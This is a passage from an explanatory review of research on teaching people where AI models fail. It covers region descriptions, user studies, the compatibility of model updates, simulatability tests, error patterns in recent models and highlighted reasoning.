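Suppose a region contains pictures of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentions highways, night and various kinds of weather, but not the lack of cars, because captions rarely describe what is missing from a picture. The search then finds a picture outside the region, of a city street at night with many cars, and one inside it, of a highway on a clear night. After two revisions, the description specifies that the highway is "clear and uncongested".

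To measure the effect of contrast, the researchers used the method to describe sets of photographs, each containing one type of object. It described the apple pictures as "fruit" without examples from outside the set, and as "apple" with those examples and five rounds of revision. The table compares the descriptions with the objects' names by meaning and by three standard caption scores.

| Method | Similarity of meaning | METEOR | ROUGE | SPICE |
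|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing caption | 39.8 | 12.9 | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| SEAL, an earlier method | 44.1 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| IntegrAI, inside examples only | 65.1 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 41.1 |
| Outside examples added, no revision | 67.0 | 25.4 | 32.6 | 43.8 |
| Five rounds of revision | 66.0 | 26.1 | 27.9 | 45.2 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 68.0 | 25.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |

All versions of IntegrAI did much better than the two simpler methods. Outside examples raised every score, but only by 1.1 to 7 points before any revision, with standard errors of about 3 to 6 points. Revision had no consistent effect, and two scores fell after five rounds. The apple example shows that contrast can help, but these averages are weak evidence that it usually makes much difference.

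Standard metrics can also give the wrong description a higher score. For the highways without cars, SEAL produced "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions", which omits traffic but got higher METEOR scores than IntegrAI's fuller description.

### Two user studies

Before using the AI, all participants saw a card with basic facts about it, including its average accuracy and the types of examples on which it did better or worse. Some then took lessons. In each lesson, they saw an example from one region along with the AI's answer, gave their own answer, and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the region's description and the recommendation to use or ignore the AI, saw how accurate people and the AI were there, and could browse more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

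The researchers also tested recommendations during the task. When an example fell into a known region, the screen showed the region's description and a recommendation on whether to use the AI. Unlike in the HotpotQA experiment, both taught and untaught participants could see the AI's answers, which makes the comparison between them fairer.

In the first study, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of Faster R-CNN, an image recognition model. Each group had 50 participants, and each participant judged 20 images per condition. In the second, people answered 15 multiple-choice MMLU questions per condition, drawn from 14 subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. The lessons covered seven regions. The table shows accuracy in both studies.

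| Condition | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| After simpler lessons | 80.4% | Not tested |

For traffic lights, lessons raised team accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6% (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Taught participants also spent less time on each image, 5.9 seconds compared with 7.8 for untaught participants. They used the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for the untaught group, so the lessons did not simply make people more suspicious of the AI.

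It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. The simpler lessons used regions from another method, DOMINO, and gave participants examples and feedback but no descriptions. The researchers point out that these lessons did not significantly improve accuracy. But accuracy was only 2.2 points higher with the full lessons, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the two may have been equally good.

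The descriptions themselves were often vague. One referred to "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit most of the photographs. Several mentioned traffic lights, which is no help to someone who is trying to find out whether there is one. The card had the same problem, because it gave the AI's accuracy as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 86% on images with none. Participants probably learned more from the examples and feedback than from the sentences. (The researchers used an early version of the prompt for these descriptions and later recommended a better one.)

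On MMLU, accuracy was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +4 points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The descriptions were clearer here, for example "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", so vague wording is a less convincing explanation for the lack of measured improvement.

Recommendations without lessons added six seconds per question and lowered MMLU accuracy to 69.8%, below the 72.9% people would have got by accepting every GPT-3.5 answer. The drop in accuracy may be due to chance, since its corrected p-value is 0.10, and recommendations alone did not lower accuracy on the traffic-light task. Still, the researchers had good reason not to recommend showing them in this form.

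### Why the lessons did not help on MMLU

The researchers suggest two main reasons: GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants, and its explanations already helped people judge its answers. They add that the card may have helped the untaught group. A later analysis, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, instead points to inaccurate descriptions and how the study measured success.

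The accuracy figures can partly test the first explanation. If people and GPT-3.5 made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 13% of questions (0.472 × 0.271). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would then score 87%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. But a lesson about a whole subject can't identify single errors. Advice to ignore GPT-3.5 raises accuracy only in subjects where people do better without it, and there may have been few of those. The unaided answers could be used to calculate what a user would score by following all seven lessons perfectly. A result close to 75% would mean the lessons could not have helped much.

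The second explanation is plausible. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that it could not answer because it was unclear which president the question referred to, and most people would take that as a warning. But everyone who worked with the AI saw its explanations, so testing this would require another group that saw only the answers. The study also can't isolate the effect of the card, because all participants received it. A card that lists weak subjects already contains much of what the lessons teach, so even the group without lessons received some teaching.

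### Descriptions written by developers

A developer who has tested a model may already know where it fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose sharing this knowledge with users in short statements, for example that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. They recommend that these "behaviour descriptions" be simple, cover only common or serious problems, and tell people what to do about them. Developers can't always fix the problems instead, because new training data may be expensive or hard to find and repairing one weakness can create others.

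The researchers tested such descriptions with 225 online workers on three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. One group worked alone, another had a simulated AI, and a third had the same AI with descriptions. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary examples, but on only two of five in one weak region and one of five in another. For those ten examples, the third group saw a warning that gave the AI's accuracy on that type of example. This was an easier test than IntegrAI's because participants did not have to remember a lesson or recognise a region.

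People with the AI and descriptions were more accurate than people working alone by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds. There was no clear difference on satellite images, where people working alone were right about 90% of the time. However, people with the AI and descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people with the AI but no descriptions. The study shows that an AI with descriptions can help, but it provides less evidence about what the descriptions add.

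The warnings helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people working alone, and adding the warning reversed that drop. On reviews, the warnings did not improve accuracy in either weak region. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not what to do about it. But a review is either real or fake, so on the type where the AI was right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. Few participants seem to have realized this, and a warning might work better if it told them to reverse the AI's answer.

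Descriptions may also make people rely more on the AI where there is no warning. On ordinary reviews, people with the AI alone were about 13 points more accurate than people without it, and those who also saw descriptions on other reviews were about 20 points more accurate. People may take a warning on some examples to mean that the others are safe, which is useful only if the developer has found all the important weaknesses.

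The two groups with AI did not differ significantly in their ratings of how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was, and whether they would use it again.

### When the model changes

What users learn about a model's weak regions can become wrong as soon as the developer updates the model. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of a compatible update, which makes no new errors where users have rightly learned to trust the system. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital, and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. If a new version is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, the doctor may make worse decisions than before.

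They measure compatibility between an old model h₁ and a new one h₂ as

C(h₁, h₂) = (number of examples both get right) / (number h₁ gets right).

Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The classifiers predicted whether someone would reoffend, fail to repay a loan or die in hospital. The later versions were better every time, but compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76.

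Developers can reduce this problem during training by adding a penalty to the usual loss L:

L_c = L + λD.

The penalty D equals the new model's loss on examples that the old model got right and zero on all others, so a higher λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in performance, but high compatibility required a larger drop.

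Updates to LLMs cause regressions too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used LLMs to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements. Switching back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements, a risk for anyone who reverts to an older version to save money. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracked how well versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met particular requirements, and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. For example, a GPT-4o update between May and August 2024 made the model 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim.

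An update can also remove the weaknesses that users have learned about. On the same set of school maths problems, *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* found five types of problem that GPT-3.5 got wrong at least a third of the time, but only one such type for GPT-4o. Someone who had learned to avoid all five types and then switched to GPT-4o might keep doing them by hand, even though at least four would no longer meet that threshold.

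Cabrera and colleagues suggest publishing new descriptions with each new version. For IntegrAI, this would mean running the new model on the old examples and searching for regions again. People's unaided answers would still be valid, but the records of when they relied on the AI would not, because they come from the old model and from people who had not yet taken the lessons. The user's prior rule would now include the old lessons, so the regions where new lessons would help most would include those where the old advice had become harmful.

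Users also need to know when a system has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term update opacity for the difficulty of seeing how an update has changed a system, and warns that people may assume the latest version is better. People seem to adjust when they choose a new model themselves. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chats of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their requests had become quite uniform but grew more varied after the switch, much like those of new users. This suggests they were exploring again, although varied wording doesn't show they had revised their beliefs about reliability. An unannounced update would give users no such reason to explore.

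### Lessons that are not about one model

General advice about LLMs stays valid longer than a list of one model's weak subjects, but it tells users less about when to expect an error. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned high school seniors either to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limits. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not reduce over-reliance.

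Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they learned how LLMs fail and practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 others did six science exercises with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

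The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, and the analysis left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the later session, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the workshop. The pupils also learned to notice incomplete prompts and poor answers, which is a different skill from knowing which subjects a model is bad at. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining general education with plain-language reports on how a particular model is likely to behave, since an MMLU score of 85% means little to most people.

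People may keep trusting a system even after being told directly about its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned that an LLM had argued for a false position in four rounds in a row. When they were unsure of their own answer to the next question, the LLM persuaded them 61% of the time, compared with 89% in a separate experiment without this feedback. Among participants who were very confident in their own answer, the rate was 21% with the feedback and 44% without it. A warning is hard to act on without a better answer to use instead. This may also have limited how much the MMLU lessons could help people who scored 53% on their own.

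## Measuring whether users have learned where a model fails

IntegrAI's lessons did not measurably improve people's accuracy on MMLU, but people may still have learned when to expect the model's errors without having better answers of their own. Some researchers therefore test users' knowledge of a model separately, by asking them to predict when it will fail or what it will answer.

### How team accuracy can hide learning

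Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 30 of them wrong. After rejecting an answer, the user guesses at random, with a 25% chance of being right.

| Wrong AI answers rejected | Correct AI answers rejected | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70% |
| 5 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 71.25% |
| 20 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 75% |
| 20 of 30 | 5 of 70 | 71.25% |

Catching 20 errors instead of 5 is a large improvement in error detection, but it adds only 3.75 points to team accuracy, and five mistaken rejections cancel it. In general,

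team accuracy = q + gE − (1 − g)M,

where q is the AI's accuracy and g is the user's chance of being right after rejecting an answer. E and M are the shares of all questions on which the user rejects a wrong answer and a correct one. With g = 0.25, each mistaken rejection costs as much as three spotted errors gain. An expert with g = 0.9 who made the same 25 rejections as the user in the last row would score 87.5%. Both know equally well when to doubt the AI, and the 16-point difference comes entirely from what they know about the subject.

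Small gains are also hard to detect. The MMLU experiment was not precise enough to rule out a gain of 3.75 points, so even an improvement from 5 to 20 spotted errors could have gone unnoticed.

Team accuracy is still the right measure if the aim is better answers under the conditions of the experiment. But outside an experiment, someone who doubts an answer can look it up or ask a colleague, so spotting the error is worth much more than a guess with a 25% chance of being right.

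### When a failure pattern is worth teaching

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Nathan Stringham and colleagues at the University of Utah tried to find out why the MMLU lessons had not worked. They started with whether there was anything to teach. A failure pattern is useful to users if it accounts for many of the model's errors and if the model is often wrong when the pattern applies. Let G be all the questions that fit a pattern, D_w the questions that the model got wrong, and D_c those it got right. Then

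coverage = |G ∩ D_w| / |D_w|

error ratio = |G ∩ D_w| / |G ∩ D_c|.

Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers per correct answer within it. (The paper's text swaps the labels for the wrong and correct sets, but its formulas and examples follow the definitions given here.)

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 of the 90 questions on fractions. The fractions pattern has a coverage of 20% (40/200) and an error ratio of 0.8 (40 wrong answers to 50 right ones). A vaguer pattern, such as "questions that need careful reasoning", might fit 600 questions, of which the model gets 150 wrong. Its coverage is 75% (150/200), but its error ratio is only 0.33 (150/450), so a user who stopped using the model for those questions would give up 450 correct answers to avoid 150 wrong ones.

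An error ratio of r corresponds to an error rate of r/(1 + r). Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern worth teaching if its ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least a third of the time. They add that the right threshold depends on the use, and that in medicine even a ratio of 0.33 may deserve a warning. The ratio has no finite value when the model gets everything in a group wrong, even though that would be the most useful pattern to know about. Stringham and colleagues found this with one type of school maths problem and left it out of their analysis as an outlier. Using the error rate instead would avoid this problem.

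To find out whether such patterns exist, they grouped MMLU questions by subject and MathCAMPS questions by educational standard, using labels that people had already assigned. MathCAMPS is a set of 4,900 maths problems for American pupils up to about age 14.

| Questions | Model | Patterns worth teaching | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU maths | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |
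| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

The 100% means only that every maths subject passed the threshold, so a single lesson, "don't use GPT-3.5 for maths", would work as well as five. Subjects in law, philosophy, physics and chemistry also passed, but none in history or biology did. GPT-3.5 therefore had weaknesses on MMLU that a teacher could name, so a lack of patterns cannot explain why the lessons failed to raise accuracy.

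However, the threshold does not account for how well users do alone. In the original experiment, people working alone answered an average of 53% of MMLU questions correctly. Someone at that level benefits from avoiding the model only when the error ratio is above about 0.9. At a ratio of 0.5, the model is right two-thirds of the time, so someone who followed the advice not to use it would usually do worse. A lesson can therefore teach people to expect errors and still lower team accuracy when they follow the lesson.

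### Finding the patterns automatically

Most collections of questions don't come with useful labels, so a program has to find the patterns in a model's errors. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four methods could recover known patterns. In the simplest, Direct, GPT-4o receives all the questions a model got wrong and describes what they have in common. In D5, it also receives questions the model got right and describes how the two groups differ. IntegrAI and a method based on mapper graphs instead group questions by their embeddings, then use GPT-4o to describe each group. A mapper graph links overlapping clusters, and the method merges linked clusters as long as this raises the product of coverage and error ratio.

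Another LLM, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Each method's score is the highest rating its descriptions received for each known pattern, averaged over the patterns. The LLM's ratings of the descriptions from Direct agreed closely with a human judge's.

| Questions and model | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
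|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| MMLU maths, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

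The researchers checked some descriptions by hand and judged that a description scoring 4 usually has enough detail to teach from, while one scoring 3 often leaves out something important. For example, "requires addition of fractions" scored 3 against a standard that covers both addition and subtraction. By this measure, Direct often came close to a usable description and IntegrAI did not. D5, which also relies on prompting, averaged about the same as IntegrAI, and mapper graphs had the best score in two of the seven rows, so the results don't show that prompting works and embeddings don't. Adding the model's step-by-step reasoning to the methods' input helped in some cases and hurt in others, partly because the descriptions then tended to mention how many steps a problem took instead of what it was about.

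These scores also don't penalise false patterns. A method that found all five real weaknesses but also reported five false ones would get full marks, even though users would learn to distrust the model where it is reliable.

Stringham and colleagues suggest that the MMLU lessons may have failed partly because the descriptions were poor. Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because users who were taught the same IntegrAI descriptions seemed to learn from them.

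### A study of 20 people

For each of 20 MMLU questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They didn't have to answer the questions themselves. They then took lessons on the AI's strengths and weaknesses, with feedback on practice questions, and judged the same 20 questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher after the lessons (p = 0.0009). The effect was large by the usual convention (Cohen's d = 0.88). Results varied widely by subject, as this selection shows.

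| Type of question | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Not covered by any description | 0% | 63% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary maths | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned all but one of the subjects on which people improved after the lessons, and none of the four on which they got worse. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't cover. Participants were taught in one lesson that the AI does well on questions related to sociology, and they may have thought this included moral dilemmas. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on only 3 afterwards. Likewise, a warning about maths and calculations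 may have discouraged them from using the AI for statistics and machine learning.

The overall improvement may also be weaker evidence that participants learned to predict errors than it seems. According to the paper's notes on the interface, a choice counted as correct if it followed from the lessons. Five of the 20 questions matched no description, so participants had to recognise that no lesson applied. Nobody could do that before the lessons, when there were no descriptions to compare the questions with. Scores on these five questions rose from 0% to 63%, which adds about 16 points to the overall score. The average gain was 11 points for participants with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 points for the rest, so these questions could account for most of the overall improvement.

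Using the same questions twice made both tests equally difficult. But participants had already thought about each question once, and practice could have improved their judgement even without lessons. A control group that judged the questions twice and did something unrelated in between would have shown how much practice helped. Practice alone is very unlikely to have taken people from 13% to 87% on global facts, though it could explain some of the smaller gains.

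The researchers first tried to recruit online workers, but several of the six in a pilot gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. After rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six responses. They then recruited from their personal network, mainly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. These participants probably try harder than strangers and may want the study to succeed. The results therefore show that attentive people can learn to apply short descriptions of a model's weaknesses, though at least one person in this group scored only 25% after the lessons.

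Asking people whether they would use the AI also doesn't show what they do once they see its answer. In the HotpotQA experiment, people with accurate written rules still used about half of the AI's wrong answers. A better test would record whether users expect the AI to be right, what they would answer alone, and which answer they finally choose. Researchers could then distinguish people who failed to learn the pattern from those who ignored it and those who had no better answer.

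### Predicting what a model will say

Another way to test what people know about a model is to ask them to predict its output. Researchers call a model simulatable if people can do this for new inputs. But someone who can predict a model's output may still not know when to rely on it. For example, a user might correctly predict that a chatbot will name a certain year without knowing whether the year is right.

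Later work followed the design of Hase and Bansal's experiments on film reviews and income data. They noticed that people can do well at predicting a model's outputs without understanding the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, anyone who can do the task will predict most of its outputs by giving the right answer. Hase and Bansal therefore chose examples so that the model was right on half of them. They also never tested participants on an input whose explanation those participants had seen, since many explanations reveal the output.

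One study used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, people study some examples and then predict the model's output for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output when the input changes. In one counterfactual example, the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" was changed to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model rated both as positive. Without an explanation, three of six predictions were right. With explanations from two methods, both of which marked "funny" as an important word, five of six were right.

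Across both datasets, one type of explanation raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. This type showed the most similar case from a small set that the model itself used for comparison. The same explanations made no clear difference in forward tests, where some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. The 9.5-point gain is modest evidence, because the paper reports 20 such comparisons and about one would look significant by chance. The gain may mean that explanations help more when people can look at them while making a prediction.

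In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to explanations that LLMs write for their own answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly was not hard to find, so its explanation would mislead the reader about the model even though it was reasonable.

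To measure this, they had LLMs write ten related yes-or-no questions for each explanation, and asked people what answer the explanation implied, if any. Let C* be the set of questions for which it implied one, h(x′) the answer a person expected to question x′, and o(x′) the model's real answer. Then

precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)],

where the sum runs over C* and each term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A second measure, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions in C*. An explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question has low generality.

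On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. Precision was similar whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards. It was also almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how convincing people found an explanation, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict. Unlike Hase and Bansal, Chen and colleagues had no condition without explanations. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed person might have done almost as well by predicting the right answer every time.

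*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared how well people and LLMs predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions with and without the model's explanations. Explanations made people's predictions more accurate and more confident. Without explanations, predictors tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how the follow-up questions were written.

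*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, compared types of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. An LLM, GPT-5 mini, tried to predict the answers of three small open models from 2024. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in correct predictions |
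|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −1 to 1 |
| Sentence and word together | 8 to 9 |
| Influential text, reworded fluently by an LLM | 2 |
| Justification written after answering | 3 to 4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18 to 24 |

Neither single words nor fluent wording helped the predictor. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama 3 gave a large gain, adding 24 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama 3's own answers and 18 when it predicted the other two models' answers, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama 3. In one published example, the reasoning points out that the passage never mentions the subject of the follow-up question, which nearly reveals the model's answer.

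Results from LLM predictors may not apply to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ConSim, a 2025 method that tests explanations of text classifiers on LLMs instead of people. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test items, so an LLM that always gave the correct label would predict 50% of their outputs. On several datasets, LLMs predicted more than 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes themselves. Explanations changed their predictions only slightly. When the researchers hid the category names so that LLMs could not rely on them, the best "explanation" was one that merely revealed the names. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on even more of a model's errors and always including an explanation that only reveals the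 category names, for comparison.

### Do current models still have teachable weaknesses?

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models still fail in ways people can name. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models in November 2026 and found that 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). An LLM sorted the errors into these categories, and a second LLM put the share of visual errors at 72%.

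In Stringham and colleagues' terms, a coverage of 73% is very high, but the error ratio can still be tiny. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers in 2.2% of all attempts. Even if all of those errors were on the benchmark's 204 vision questions, its error ratio there would be only about 0.06, far below the threshold of 0.5. Teaching users not to use this model for pictures would do more harm than good. Better advice would be to check its counts and directions when they matter, which takes some time but doesn't lose any correct answers.

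More computing time does little to reduce these errors. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and measured how often a model got all four right on four attempts each. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, this rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for maths and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision questions. A user can therefore reduce errors on text puzzles by choosing a higher reasoning setting, but should expect little improvement on questions about pictures.

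Errors within a group of variants are harder to describe. Different models often failed on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed on one question, which accounted for 78 errors, while the other three questions together accounted for 11. An error that most models share is not random, but a user cannot predict it if the question looks just like three others that the models can answer.

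On harder pictures, some patterns easily pass the threshold. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested 21 visual abilities. Before an update added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed on 61.8% of the counting questions in all three attempts, so each had an error ratio of at least 1.6. The best model read text in pictures correctly only 45.3% of the time. Whether to teach "don't rely on it for counting" therefore depends on how hard the user's pictures are.

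Users also can't always recognise a cause of failure in advance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at intuitive questions about pictures, and traced 53% to perception and 41% to inferring something that the picture doesn't show directly. The largest single cause, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue. This may be useful to developers, but it is less useful to users, because a user who could tell which cue was decisive would have little need for the model.

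For text questions, the clearest candidate is a familiar word with an unfamiliar meaning. About 8% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' tests came from models answering the well-known version of a question whose details had changed. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied a similar problem in documents that define their own terms. One contract uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether a distributor must report the misuse of a similar name that isn't on the list. It answered incorrectly without the definition and correctly with it. Definitions can easily be missing in practice because many systems show the model only a few passages from a long document. In Wu and Xiao's contract tests, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

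They also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked questions without giving the definitions.

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong answers | GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

For common words with new meanings, the error ratios are 0.79 and 0.57, so this pattern passes the threshold even for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek V4 Flash also made 78% of GPT-6 Astra's errors, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated, so a lesson about these words might stay useful when a user switches to another model.

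Users are unlikely to discover these errors by questioning the model further. When Wu and Xiao put the same questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash ten more times, it repeated 41% of its original wrong answers every time. For redefined common words, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Its accuracy on the invented vocabularies rose from 70% to 97% when it was given the original definitions, but only to 71% when it wrote its own. Definitions helped GPT-5.6 Terra less with real contracts, correcting 163 of its 320 errors but turning 83 correct answers into wrong ones.

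LLMs wrote most of the questions and answer keys, and some were faulty. One of the researchers checked 27 questions, mostly ones with disputed keys, and found 14 invalid or not supported by the source. The results for the invented vocabularies are the most reliable, since two other models agreed with 18 of the 20 keys they checked there, compared with 13 of 20 for contracts.

This weakness would be easier to teach than most, because contracts usually capitalise the terms they define. A user could learn to look for a capitalised word in the relevant clause and give the model its definition before relying on the answer. Unlike a warning that the model is weak on a subject, this advice also tells people how to get a better answer. Wu and Xiao tested only models, so an experiment with users is still needed to show whether people notice these terms when they need to.

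## What highlights do to the checking of an answer

A user who knows that a model often misreads redefined words must still decide whether it has misread a particular clause. Designers often try to make this check easier by highlighting a few words in the question, the source text or the answer. Highlights can save time, and many people find them helpful, but there is little evidence that they make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

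### Three things a highlight can mean

Highlights that look the same can mean different things. An attribution highlight marks the words that most influenced the model's output. LIME finds these by deleting words and seeing how the output changes, while other methods trace the output back through the model. An evidence highlight marks words that support the answer. An LLM can also tag what it presents as the key facts while it writes. These tags are generated text, so they can be wrong like any other part of the answer.

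| Highlight | Where the words come from | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A calculation of which words affected the output | Whether those words support the answer |
| Evidence | A person or program looking for support | Whether the model used those words, and whether others contradict them |
| Key facts tagged by the model | The model's own text | Whether the model used those words, and whether they support the answer |

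Researchers call a highlight faithful if it matches how the model reached its output, and plausible if it matches what people would consider important. A highlight can be both and still mislead. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) includes a question about what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. The passage gives the title as Khagan, and adds in brackets that he was also "posthumously declared" the founder of the Yuan dynasty. The language model BERT answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty", and an attribution method highlighted "posthumously declared". Those words may well have led BERT to its answer. But a user who takes them as evidence sees "posthumously", a word from the question, right beside the answer, and has little reason to go back to the sentence about Khagan.

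### Highlighted Chain of Thought

LLMs often give better answers if they write out their reasoning first, a technique known as chain of thought. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, add highlights to this reasoning:

1. The model repeats the question and puts a numbered tag around each key fact.
2. It writes its reasoning and puts the same number around every phrase that refers to that fact.
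3. A short program turns each number into a colour.

Suppose a question says that a family receives $0.50 for every 12 cans it recycles and has collected 144 cans. The highlights show "144 cans" in the question and "144" in the calculation in the same colour, so the user can check at a glance that the model used the right number.

The prompt includes eight worked examples for each kind of task. To produce them, the researchers tagged 15 questions and answers by hand, counting a phrase as a key fact if it was necessary for answering the question. GPT-4o then tagged more examples in the same way.

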